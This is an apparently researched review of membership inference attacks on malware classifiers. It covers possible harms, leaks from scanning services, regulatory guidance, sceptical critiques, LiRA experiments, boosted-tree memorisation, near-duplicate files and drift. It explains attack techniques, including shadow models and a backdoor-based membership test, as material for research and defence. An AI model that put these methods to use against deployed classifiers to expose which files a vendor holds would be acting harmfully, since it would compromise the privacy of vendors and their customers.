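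Canale's experiment with a missing toolchain supports part of this argument by showing that a gap in a collection can create a blind spot. But it produced false alarms, not missed malware, and Canale knew where the gap was because he had made it. An outsider would have to find a gap by inferring facts about the collection as a whole, and a classifier may still detect a family it never trained on. As CrowdStrike noted, security companies do treat their collections as sensitive, partly to hide defenders' capabilities.

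### An outsider learns what an organisation runs, or that someone attacked it

Lesley Carhart, who led a security incident response team, described the third harm in Krebs on Security's *Beware of Security by Press Release* (2017), though about VirusTotal rather than classifiers. An attacker who could identify the files that a target organisation had uploaded, even only by their hashes, could learn which software, operating systems and document types the organisation used. The same week, the security firm DirectDefense warned that companies may expose sensitive data when developers scan internal programs with such services, according to *Carbon Black EDR Service Exposing Customer Data Through Cloud Scanning* (Lemos, 2017).

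Suppose criminals get a copy of the invoicing program from a former contractor. If they find that it was in a vendor's training set, they can guess that the company has used the program recently and that the vendor's product runs on its machines. They might then send the staff a fake update. The company would have done nothing more than run antivirus software with the default settings.

Evidence of an incident could be more damaging. Ransomware groups sometimes build a separate version of their program for each victim. If one of those versions appears in a training set, the victim or its investigators have probably given it to a vendor. The group would learn that the victim had sought help, and a journalist or investor with a copy of the file could confirm a breach that the company hadn't announced. NIST makes a similar point about medical research, where being in a study of patients with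 a rare disease in itself reveals something private.

A classifier reveals less than the repository Carhart had in mind, where an attacker could tell which files came from the target. A classifier's score doesn't show who submitted a file, so a positive result for a popular PDF reader reveals nothing about any one organisation. The argument works only for files that can already be linked to a single organisation, and even those may have reached the vendor through a supplier or contractor.

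### A rival studies an expensive collection

The fourth attacker is another security company. Truex and colleagues say a dataset's owner risks leaking "business value or trade secrets". IBM's *Membership inference attack* warns that competitors may learn about how a model was trained, which could let them replicate or tamper with it. IBM discusses foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but an antivirus vendor also has a lot to lose, because a large private collection takes years of customer relationships and sharing agreements to build.

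A rival could use what it learned to decide which sources to buy or which kinds of malware to collect, and the original vendor would lose some of the advantage it had paid for. Membership inference is a poor tool for this, though, because the rival can test only files it already has. It would learn how far the two collections overlap, but it would need property inference or reconstruction to learn about the files it lacks, which are the ones worth copying.

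### Confidential files on shared scanning services

All four harms depend on the collections containing something worth hiding. For the third, there is plenty of evidence that organisations send confidential files to scanning services. In each of the following cases, the files themselves were exposed on a scanning service or sandbox (a closed environment for running suspicious files), rather than leaked through a model.

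In 2019, the Israeli security company Otorio found thousands of unprotected files on VirusTotal from companies in the pharmaceutical, industrial, automotive and food industries. According to Carrier Management (2019), they included factory blueprints, and Otorio's chief executive said his firm could have used the files to plan a break-in to a production floor. Otorio specialises in protecting industrial systems, so it has a commercial interest in this warning. It found no document on VirusTotal that anyone had used in an attack. VirusTotal replied that it screens customers before giving them access, cuts off those who abuse the data and removes files uploaded by mistake.

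Some organisations upload files to VirusTotal automatically. According to ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads*, the confidential attachments that the German information security office warned about in March 2022 included its own security warnings, which were marked to restrict who could see them. ThreatDown's writer also searched VirusTotal for "invoice.pdf" and got about 17,680 results. Some were malicious, but the writer judged that most should never have been available to others.

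Researchers at the security company Cyjax examined just three days of submissions to three public scanning services and, according to Techzine, collected more than 200 documents, mostly invoices and purchase orders. Security Affairs reports that one document appeared to be a US Central Command form for requesting military aircraft, with names and contact details, and that others were medical or legal. Techzine adds that even routine purchase orders can reveal enough about a company's internal processes to help criminals plan a targeted attack.

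Security products can also expose their customers' data. In August 2017, DirectDefense accused a competitor, Carbon Black, of leaking customers' data because its Cb Response product could send suspicious files to VirusTotal, whose paying customers could download them. Carbon Black answered that the feature was off by default and that it warned customers about the privacy risk. Krebs on Security called the accusation overblown, and the security expert Adrian Sanabria pointed out that dozens of other vendors had similar features. A week later, Carbon Black disclosed a separate bug found in an internal review. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that the Mac version of Cb Response could mistake Word files, PDFs and plain text for unknown programs and upload them. The bug had been in the product for about three months and affected a small number of customers who had turned on VirusTotal submissions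 and used certain other applications, such as Spotify.

False alarms can also lead people to upload harmless documents. BornCity reports that Microsoft Defender XDR, a security product for organisations, wrongly labelled links to Adobe's document cloud as malicious. Worried users submitted the links to the sandbox ANY.RUN. Its operators counted more than 1,700 sensitive documents within a short time, and those submitted through free accounts became public.

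VirusTotal itself has made this kind of mistake. Its *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023) explains that an employee accidentally uploaded a list of premium customers, with company names and account administrators' email addresses. The Hacker News' *VirusTotal Data Leak* (2023) reports that the list included accounts linked to the FBI, the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. VirusTotal removed the file within an hour, and only partners and premium customers could have seen it. Some customers had set up automatic searches for new files mentioning their own internet domains, and the list triggered their alerts. These searches were meant to catch attacks such as phishing, but they also let paying customers easily find a file by its contents.

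These cases show that confidential files reach the services, but not that vendors train on them. Public data makes it plausible that they do. EMBER2024's training set describes 26,000 benign PDFs, all of which came through VirusTotal, so a model trained on that set has learned from uploaded documents, though only from their features. Some of the PDFs are probably ordinary business documents like the ones ThreatDown found.

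### How official guidance classes the risk

NIST classes membership inference as a privacy attack. It says the attack is "of great concern" when an organisation releases a model trained on user data, and that attackers can use it as a building block for extracting the data itself. NIST's taxonomy has a section on real-world poisoning attacks, including the one on VirusTotal, but no such section on privacy attacks, for which its evidence comes from research.

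MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Infer Training Data Membership* defines the technique broadly, to cover both single examples and "global characteristics" of the training data, and warns that a model could leak personal information or protected intellectual property. The 2026 version of ATLAS rates the maturity of membership inference as "Feasible", which appears to be the lowest of three levels, below "Demonstrated" and "Realized". It rates both model extraction and training data poisoning as "Realized".

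OWASP (2023), a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists membership inference fourth among ten machine learning security risks. Its example involves financial data, while NIST's example involves medical data. These lists are good evidence that security specialists consider the attack possible and worth planning for, but they don't measure how likely it is to succeed against a malware classifier.

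Some malware researchers also assume the risk exists without measuring it. In *Don't Trust Us*, Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026) divide the privacy risks of Android malware detectors into three kinds, which arise from data collection, feature extraction, and training and inference. The last kind includes membership inference and model inversion. They compare published detectors and assign this risk to every one that uses machine learning, even those that only examine an app's code. The only detector without it relies on signatures. They based these ratings on each detector's design and didn't attack any of them. Their own system addresses only the other two kinds of risk.

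### When a trained model counts as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable living people. It doesn't protect a company's secrets as such, so it doesn't cover the invoicing program unless the file contains something like the developer's name. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology.

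The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators decide case by case, and they can ask how well the developer tested the model against known attacks, including membership inference. If the model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to it as well as to the original files, so a company needs a legal basis for keeping it or passing it on.

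The board set no error rate at which a membership attack makes a model personal data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate best fits the legal standard of "reasonably likely", because it counts the members that an attacker can identify with confidence. The paper also cites 2025 guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator in the UK, which has its own data protection law. Hogan Lovells' *Model inversion and membership inference* describes a hypothetical example from the same regulator, in which an attacker combines a hospital's predictive model with other personal information to work out whether someone visited that hospital while it was collecting the data.

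Whether a malware classifier exposes personal data probably depends on what the vendor trained it on and what the model retains. Uploaded PDFs can contain names and addresses, and a Windows program can contain its developer's name in a file path or signing certificate. Boosted trees trained on counts and hashed features don't store readable text, so a regulator would have little reason to expect anyone to extract a name from them. A network that reads raw bytes is harder to judge because it has processed the text itself. Even revealing that a file was in the training data could matter under the GDPR if the file was about one person. For example, someone who had a copy of an employee's medical certificate might learn that it had passed through a security product, but nothing more about the employee's health.

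## The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics accept that membership inference works in experiments but argue that these favour the attacker. Researchers often attack models that no company would sell, and they usually draw half of the candidate samples from the training data. A real attacker faces worse odds and may have easier ways to get the same information.

### False alarms when members are rare

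*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) raised an early form of this objection. The attacker had full access to the model, unlimited queries and the true membership of up to 80% of the images. Against one network trained on CIFAR-100, an attack had a precision of 87%, but the test set contained five members for every non-member, so calling every image a member would have given 83%. The attack also wrongly labelled 64% of the non-members as members. With one member for every five non-members, its precision fell to 21%.

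Most of the difficulty came from images that the network classified correctly, because its confidence in them revealed little about membership. For one CIFAR-10 network with 94% test accuracy, the attack was right about these images only 52% of the time. A good malware classifier classifies nearly all its files correctly, so membership would be hard to infer this way for nearly all of them. LiRA, which came a year later, adjusts for how easy each example is to classify and can find some members at false-positive rates far below 64%, but members are still just as rare.

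Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker runs it on 100,000 files.

| Share of members among the files | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The same attack can leave membership likely or unlikely, depending on the starting odds. If an attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50. Even odds become 50 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only about 1 to 20.

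A rival who checks a huge collection of samples to see which ones a vendor has would probably be near the bottom of the table. The base-rate argument barely applies to a criminal group that already suspects the vendor has its tool, though a sceptic could answer that such a group might abandon the tool anyway.

### Five conditions for a real threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, set out five conditions that must all hold before they count membership inference as a real threat. They then checked 61 combinations of attack and dataset, covering 13 influential attacks on neural networks. None of the datasets contained malware.

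| Condition | What it requires | How the published attacks did |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | Membership reveals something new and certain about someone | No dataset covered a whole population, so no inference about a person was certain |
| Good generalisation | Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information passed |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information passed |
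| Reliable attack | Almost no false positives, and at least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 combinations passed |
| Affordable attack | No more than one extra model to train, and a fairly simple test | 5 of 13 attacks passed |

No attack met all of the last four conditions. The closest was a reliable attack on a network that classified handwritten digits well, but it needed 50 extra models and identified only one training example. LiRA passed the reliability test on four of its five datasets but needed too much computation.

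The disclosure condition fits malware classifiers worst. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can't be certain of learning a person's confidential details unless the training data cover the whole population, because someone else might share the details the attacker already knows. But if the data cover everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is included. They call this the membership paradox. The criminal group, however, already has the whole tool and isn't trying to learn a hidden detail about anyone. It wants to know whether the vendor has the file, and the answer is informative because no vendor has every file in the world.

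The condition makes more sense for the invoicing program. Membership wouldn't prove that the company had submitted it, and the vendor might have trained on last month's version rather than the one the attacker holds. Membership also reveals less when the training data are broader. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) write that membership may be harmless if a model's training data come from the general population, but revealing if they come from a narrow group of patients. Similarly, a classifier trained only on evidence from break-ins would reveal much more than a global vendor's.

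A commercial malware classifier should easily meet the conditions on generalisation and competitiveness. Most published attacks that succeeded were against models that fail at least one of these conditions, which supports the sceptics. Jebreel and colleagues partly blame the way researchers set up their tests. Researchers often hold back as much as half of the available data for shadow models, which makes the target overfit more, whereas a vendor would train its classifier on all the data it had.

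The reliability condition is very strict. If 10% of the candidates are members, a precision of 95% requires a true-positive rate at least 171 times the false-positive rate. An attack that finds 5% of members could then wrongly flag at most about 0.03% of non-members. That standard suits a public claim about a named person, but a criminal group deciding whether to stop using a tool might act on a 60% chance. Jebreel and colleagues accept that less certain results can still give an attacker leads to investigate.

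Their cost condition is less convincing for malware. They count an attack as expensive if it needs two or more extra models, because the attacker's effort would then rival the defender's. But boosted trees take so little computing to train that a ransomware group or an intelligence agency could easily train dozens of shadow models. Suitable training files would be harder to get than computing time.

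### LiRA against better-trained models

The same three researchers and a fourth colleague also carried out the 2026 re-evaluation of LiRA, so the two main sceptical papers aren't independent. Jebreel and Sánchez kept LiRA's 256 shadow models, used each one as the target in turn, and assumed that the attacker had data from the same source as the target's.

They compared standard training with training under stronger precautions against overfitting. Some tests also used transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. The table shows the share of members that LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

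| Dataset | Standard training | Precautions | Precautions and transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.27% | – | 0.11% |
| Shopping records | 4.5% | 0.8% | – |

On CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0% as the leakage fell. The traffic-sign network was 98.7% accurate even with standard training, and LiRA did less than three times as well as guessing against it. That accuracy is the closest to what a malware vendor would expect. On the shopping records, which look more like the rows of numbers that boosted trees use, the precautions reduced the leakage by a factor of five but lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%. Some of the precautions involve cropping or rotating images, so the reductions on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to programs.

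The CIFAR-10 network with standard training would have passed the review's test of generalisation. Its accuracy was about six points higher on training images (99.9%) than on new ones (93.6%), yet LiRA found a tenth of its training images. The network usually classified both kinds of image correctly, but with far more confidence for those it had trained on. Its average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, and the precautions reduced this ratio to 1.9. Across 41 set-ups, models with higher ratios consistently leaked more. A vendor could calculate the ratio for its own classifier without running an attack, though a low ratio can also mean that the model has learned too little.

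Jebreel and Sánchez also changed how the attacker chooses a threshold. Most earlier tests set it using the target model's own scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker wouldn't have. With that advantage, LiRA produced no false positives at its strictest setting. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set the threshold using the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On CIFAR-10 models trained with precautions, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied greatly from one target model to the next.

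Precision on those models averaged 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. LiRA found only about 56 of each model's 25,000 members. With transfer learning added, precision fell to 71% and 49%. But on the overfitted models it stayed at 99% and 95%, so having few members among the candidates and using realistic thresholds did little to protect badly trained models.

LiRA's results were also hard to repeat. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% each time. LiRA flagged 4,833 training images in at least one run but only 367 (7.6%) in all 12. Any two runs shared about half of their flagged images.

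Differences between training runs make it hard for a vendor to compile a definitive list of its exposed files, but they don't necessarily protect those files. Customers use one particular model, and Jebreel and Sánchez accept that these differences don't make that model safe. A vendor that retrains regularly might also expose a file in one release that was well hidden in the last, giving a patient attacker several chances.

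LiRA is still useful for ranking files by risk. The order of all 50,000 images was similar from run to run, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between pairs. The 500 most exposed images in one run included 330 of the 500 most exposed in another. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed within the top 6%. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore recommend using LiRA to find the riskier part of a collection, rather than as proof that a model exposes particular files. A malware vendor could use such a ranking to decide which files to look at before release.

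Tests like LiRA may also exaggerate the risk for a statistical reason. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually draw the training sets for all their shadow models from one fixed pool. The sets overlap, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. If each set contains a fraction r of the pool, the measured variance is roughly 1 − r times the true variance. Researchers often use half of the pool, which roughly halves the measured variance and makes the "with" and "without" curves look too narrow.

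In the earlier LiRA example, the invoicing program's score gave odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of membership. If the true variance were double the measured one, the odds would be only e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, and an attacker who started from even odds would end up 82% sure instead of 95%. This is the largest correction the formula allows for a half-sized sample. The actual correction should be smaller, because some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training, which doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

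### Easier ways to learn the same thing

Even a reliable attack would matter little if the attacker could get the same information more easily. The criminal group could look up its tool's hash on a shared scanning service, which takes seconds and doesn't involve sending the file. A match would show that someone had submitted that exact file, and vendors may well have received it from the service. The group could also scan the tool with the vendor's product. If the product names the tool's family instead of giving a general warning, the vendor probably already knows about it.

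These checks can also mislead. A vendor may have a file even if its hash is missing, because a customer may have sent it directly, and a product may give a general warning about a file the vendor doesn't have. Scanning a secret tool with a connected product could also send the vendor a copy. But most membership attacks carry the same risk, because they also require the attacker to run the file through the product. They are also no better at showing that a vendor lacks a file.

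Other attackers also have easier methods. Someone who wants to know what software a company uses may find the company's documents on a public scanning service, as Otorio and Cyjax did, and read them. The documents would reveal far more than an attack on the classifier, which gives only a statistical hint about whether a file the attacker already has was in the training data. If the training data came from EMBER2024, the attacker can look up the file's hash instead, because the dataset lists the hash of every file.

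An intruder choosing between several tools may also care more about what a product detects than about what its maker has collected. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Black Box* that outsiders can use the verdicts of commercial antivirus products alone to learn a great deal about how those products detect malware.

The argument that attackers have easier ways to get the same information is based on what they could do, not on what they are known to have done. It is strongest for malware already in circulation and for documents uploaded to shared services. It is weaker for a file that one customer sent privately to the vendor, because a hash lookup would find nothing and the classifier might hold the only trace an outsider could reach.

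### The few files that averages hide

The main reply to the sceptics is that most of their figures are averages over many examples, while an attacker may care about only one file. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) made this point early. It measured success only on records that looked vulnerable, because a real attacker would probably choose a few such targets instead of attacking every record.

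In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how large the difference can be. They used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, enough to measure LiRA's error rates for each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed image's membership 99.9% of the time. Exposure fell quickly after that, though LiRA still found 63% of members among the 500 most exposed images, 1% of the collection. Many of the most exposed images were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck", or unusual, such as a boat on land. Carlini and colleagues had already picked out both kinds.

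Aerni and colleagues also describe a hypothetical defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular example was in the training set and nothing about any other. The chosen example has no privacy. But in a test on 100,000 examples, an attack's true-positive rate could exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so the defence would appear almost perfect. Adding more safe examples to the test would make the defence look even better, though the chosen example would be just as exposed.

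Averages over different training sets can mislead in the same way. According to *Lost in the Averages* (2024), a record's risk depends heavily on the other records in the dataset, and because the usual tests average over many datasets, they wrongly class many records as low risk. A company's in-house program might be hard to detect in a collection full of similar business software but stand out in one with little of it. Knolle and colleagues also found that average measures can severely underestimate the risk to individual patients, and that the number of highly exposed patients increased substantially with model capacity.

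Jälkö and colleagues add that a single threshold for all examples produces a different false-positive rate for each one. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members overall could therefore be much more or less trustworthy for the one file an attacker has in mind.

The sceptics' partial answer is that better training may reduce the number of files that are exposed every time. Aerni and colleagues measured exposure on models trained as in the original LiRA experiments, without the stronger precautions that Jebreel and Sánchez later used. When Jebreel and Sánchez compared the nine most confidently detected images from each of several runs with those precautions, they found little overlap. However, none of these experiments shows that better training reduces the number of files exposed every time to zero.

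An attacker with suitable data can also use shadow models to measure how far apart the "with" and "without" curves are for a particular file before sending anything to the vendor's product. The attacker can then give up on any file whose curves overlap. A low average for the rest of the collection doesn't protect a file whose curves are far apart.

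## Whether malware classifiers remember individual files

Hardly anyone has tested whether a malware classifier reveals which files it was trained on. There seems to be no published membership attack on a model trained on EMBER, or on one that uses Drebin, a standard way of describing Android apps by features such as permissions, calls to Android's built-in functions and network addresses in the code. Massidda and colleagues rated Android detectors for this risk but attacked none of them. A lack of data or computing power can't explain this gap, because EMBER's features are public, anyone can look up which files are in its training set, and boosted trees take little computing to train.

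One thesis from Macquarie University, *Membership Inference Via Backdooring In Image-Based Malware Classification*, describes a direct test. The researcher converted malware files into greyscale images and trained five standard image networks on them. A small share of the malware images carried an added pattern and the label "benign", so a network trained on them would learn to associate the pattern with harmless files. Someone who knows the pattern can compare the network's outputs for marked and unmarked images, and a clear difference suggests that the marked ones were in the training set. The abstract reports that the test worked when marked images made up 1% of the training data, but gives no error rates.

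This experiment shows that networks can learn a planted signal shared by many files, but not that they remember one ordinary file. Planting the signal in 1% of a training set the size of EMBER2024's would require about 26,000 files, and the vendor would also have to label them benign. The invoicing program has no planted marker, so its risk depends on what a classifier remembers without one.

### Evidence from models that find flaws in code

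Models that look for security flaws in source code offer a closer comparison, because they also sort code into two classes. In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of neural network to label functions as vulnerable or safe: BiLSTM and BiGRU, which read code as a sequence, and CodeBERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of code. They used 22,000 functions, 20,000 generated by a test suite and 2,000 from a US database of real vulnerabilities. For each target model, they trained one shadow model and then an attack model, much as Shokri and colleagues had done.

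They also varied the attack model's inputs. Logits are the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. The table gives each attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

| What the attack model sees | BiLSTM | BiGRU | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
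| Logits | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Logits and the network's internal summary of the code | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Loss | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Logits and loss | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that these models are highly vulnerable and suggest that weak signals in the logits and the loss become strong in combination. The last row is hard to believe, though. With two classes, the loss for a vulnerable function is log(1 + e^(s − v)), where s and v are the logits for "safe" and "vulnerable". Anyone who has the logits and the correct label can calculate the loss, so adding the loss to the logits gives the attack model no new information except the label. For every function that the network classifies correctly, the logits already reveal the label. The networks were highly accurate, so the loss adds information for only a small minority of functions, which isn't enough to improve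 the attack from guessing to near-perfect detection.

The reported losses are also strange. BiGRU's median loss was 5.85 for members and 5.98 for non-members. A loss of 5.85 means the network gave the correct label a probability of about 0.3%, yet the same networks were usually right, with confidence close to 1. Either the losses are on another scale, or the experiment recorded them differently for members and non-members. The second possibility could explain the near-perfect attacks, but that is a guess.

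The first row is more relevant to malware products, because a malware score gives an attacker the same information as confidence. An attack that used confidence alone did no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence of safety. Liao and colleagues applied one rule to all functions, while LiRA adjusts for each example, and they didn't report how many members the attacks found at a low false-positive rate. Functions from a single test suite may also closely resemble one another, which would make any one of them hard to pick out.

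### What boosted trees may retain

Neither the thesis nor the vulnerability study tested attacks on boosted trees, the baseline model for both EMBER datasets. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) summarise their earlier study of tree-based classifiers. They wanted a way to screen models with little computation before secure research centres release them. They looked for warning signs in each model's structure and predictions, drawing partly on k-anonymity, which requires every record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Models that showed these signs were usually vulnerable to membership attacks, but many vulnerable models didn't show them.

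Some tree-based models therefore do leak membership, and a check that takes little compute can miss the leak. In the later paper, Preen and Smith ran LiRA on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a table of 58,310 rows with 180 numeric features. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the generalisation gap was also a weak and inconsistent guide to how many members the attack found.

One way to apply k-anonymity to a malware classifier is to count the training files that land in the same leaf as a given file in every tree. All of those files get the same score. Joyce and colleagues required at least 100 training files in each leaf, but this doesn't guarantee that 99 other files match a given file in every tree. A file can share its leaf with at least 99 others in each of 500 trees and still be the only one with its combination of leaves, because the others can differ from tree to tree.

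A minimum leaf size doesn't cap one file's influence either. Boosting concentrates on the remaining errors, so a file that the earlier trees got wrong counts for far more than its neighbours. For example, a leaf might hold 100 benign files, with the trees so far scoring 99 of them at 0.001 and the invoicing program at 0.9. The errors add up to 99 × 0.001 + 0.9, or about 1.0, and the program accounts for 90% of that. LightGBM's usual rule divides this total by the sum of p(1 − p) over all the files, where p is each file's score, and reverses the sign. That sum is about 0.19, so the leaf's value is −5.3 before the model scales it down by a fixed learning rate. If another ordinary file replaced the program, the value would be −1.0 before scaling.

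The new value applies to every file in the leaf, but only a file that lands in the affected leaves in tree after tree gets the full effect. Harmless programs that a product once flagged by mistake are in this position when the vendor adds them to the next training set. The calculation shows how trees could remember such a file, but measuring how often they do would take an experiment.

### Different files with the same features

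A feature-based classifier uses only a file's row of features. If two files have the same row, the classifier gives them the same score, and swapping one for the other in the training set would not change the model. An attacker therefore cannot determine from the model which of the two was in the training set, even with white-box access.

In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) measured how often the features of an Android test app exactly matched those of an older app in the training data. They used two public collections with Drebin features. In the collection from 2012 to 2018, about 10% to 40% of the test apps had a match, depending on the month and on how many apps had been added to the training set. In the collection from 2019 to 2021, about 10% to 30% did. These figures include apps that matched the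 training data of any of the models compared, so the share for a single model would be somewhat lower.

They also examined 96,000 apps from Google Play, this time counting near matches as well as exact ones. A neural network turned a map of each app's code into a list of numbers, and a test app counted as a near match if its list was almost identical to a training app's. Exact and near matches together often made up more than half of the test apps.

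If 30% of new apps had an exact match in the training set, an attack that recognised every row of features in the training data would find all the members but also flag 30% of the non-members. Its precision would be 77% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 3% with one member in every hundred candidates. To bring the false-positive rate down to 0.1%, the attacker would have to ignore every app that might have a match and flag only unusual ones.

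Exact matches are probably rarer among Windows programs. EMBER's features include a histogram of all the bytes in a file, so changing a single byte usually changes the file's row of features. But decision trees check only whether each value is above or below a threshold, so two slightly different rows can reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same score. MalConv can also give two different files the same score, because at most 128 stretches of each file affect the score.

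When Liu and colleagues removed the exact matches from the test data, most detectors did worse. The researchers attributed this to models memorising apps instead of learning general signs of malware. On the 2019 to 2021 collection, with 50 newly labelled apps added to the training set each month, removing the matches raised the share of malware missed from 30% to 56% for a neural detector by Chen and colleagues, and from 50% to 58% for boosted trees. But on the older collection, the trees' miss rate hardly changed (32% before and 31% after). Apps with many lookalikes may also be the easiest to recognise, so the worse results can't be attributed entirely to memorisation.

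### Recognising the family instead of the file

Near-duplicates can keep LiRA from detecting that a file was in the training data, even when the file's features are unique. Suppose the attacker's pool contains 2,000 variants from one ransomware family. Each shadow model trains on about half of the pool, so a model that never trained on one variant has still trained on about 1,000 others. The converted values might average 7.00 for models trained without the variant and 7.05 for models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves almost coincide, so the vendor's score gives the attacker almost no evidence of whether the vendor trained on that file.

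The same relatives make it easier to detect that the family was in the training set. If the attacker trains another set of models without any of the 2,000 variants, the average might drop to 2. A value of 7 from the vendor's classifier would then favour the family's presence in the training set by e^12.5, or about 270,000 to 1. But a new variant that the vendor had never received would also get about 7, so an attacker who concluded that this particular file was in the training set would be wrong, even though its family was.

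Medical researchers have seen the same confusion. Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge (2026), in *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics*, studied an attack that compares a person's blood measurements with the averages published by a medical study. When they removed 16 of the 65 people with prostate cancer from the study group, the attack gave similar results for those 16 and the 49 who remained, so it couldn't separate participants from others with the same disease. Across 19 diseases, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found on average 28 percentage points more members in groups that shared a disease than in random groups of the same size. It used published averages rather than a trained model, so its numbers don't carry over to malware, though the pattern does.

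How much this mistake matters depends on what the attacker wants to know. If a vendor trained on the March version of the invoicing program and a competitor tests the June version, a positive result is wrong about the June file but still suggests that someone gave the vendor the company's software. If a criminal group built its tool from a kit that hundreds of others use, a positive result may show only that the vendor knows the kit.

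An in-house program may be easier to identify as training data if few other files resemble it. Preen and Smith describe LiRA as particularly strong on rare or outlier records, which fits what Carlini and colleagues and Aerni and colleagues found with unusual images. They also warn that some attacks that need less computation, which set their thresholds from comparable records, may do badly where such records are scarce, and that this is often where the risk is greatest. A program that only one company uses isn't necessarily unusual to a classifier, though. If the developer built it with a popular compiler and standard libraries, its features may look much like those of thousands of other business programs.

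Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, describe earlier work on the "privacy onion effect", in which removing some records from a training set exposes others that had been safe among them. They tested methods that try to make a trained image classifier forget chosen examples without retraining it from scratch. In some cases, examples that stayed in the training set became easier to identify. If a customer asked a vendor to delete most versions of the invoicing program, any remaining version could become easier to identify for the same reason.

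### When non-members are newer than members

Malware changes quickly, so a classifier soon meets files that differ from its training data. In *Witnessing Erosion of Membership Inference Defenses*, Na, Kim and Shin (2023) argue that this drift makes membership attacks more dangerous because it widens the generalisation gap. They mention malware classification as a task affected by drift, but their six main tests used faces, standard image collections and census records.

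The researchers trained two classifiers using a collection of more than 20,000 faces. One learned to predict race from the faces of people over 20, and its non-members were 20 or younger. The other learned to predict age group from the faces of people in four racial groups, and its non-members came from a fifth. For the other datasets, the researchers created artificial drift by changing the scaling of the non-members' values. They left the members unchanged in every test.

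Four attacks, including the gap attack and thresholds on confidence and entropy, were tested against five defences. All five defences used early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Four of them added another measure, such as combining several models, training against a simulated attacker or adding noise to the outputs. The table gives the accuracy of the confidence attack, averaged over the five defences.

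| Task | Attack accuracy without drift | Attack accuracy with drift | Classifier accuracy on new data without drift | Classifier accuracy on new data with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: race | 53.2% | 59.0% | 71.9% | 56.1% |
| Faces: age group | 52.4% | 61.3% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 68.6% | 88.6% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1% | 65.6% | 66.8% | 48.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50.4% | 82.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
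| Census records: income | 49.8% | 57.7% | 84.0% | 76.0% |

The other attacks improved similarly, except that the gap attack did slightly worse on the age task. A classifier's accuracy was a poor indicator of the effect, because the confidence attack gained nine points on the age task even though accuracy was higher with drift than without. Na and colleagues conclude that drift severely threatens membership privacy and that an attacker need only prepare a drifted dataset.

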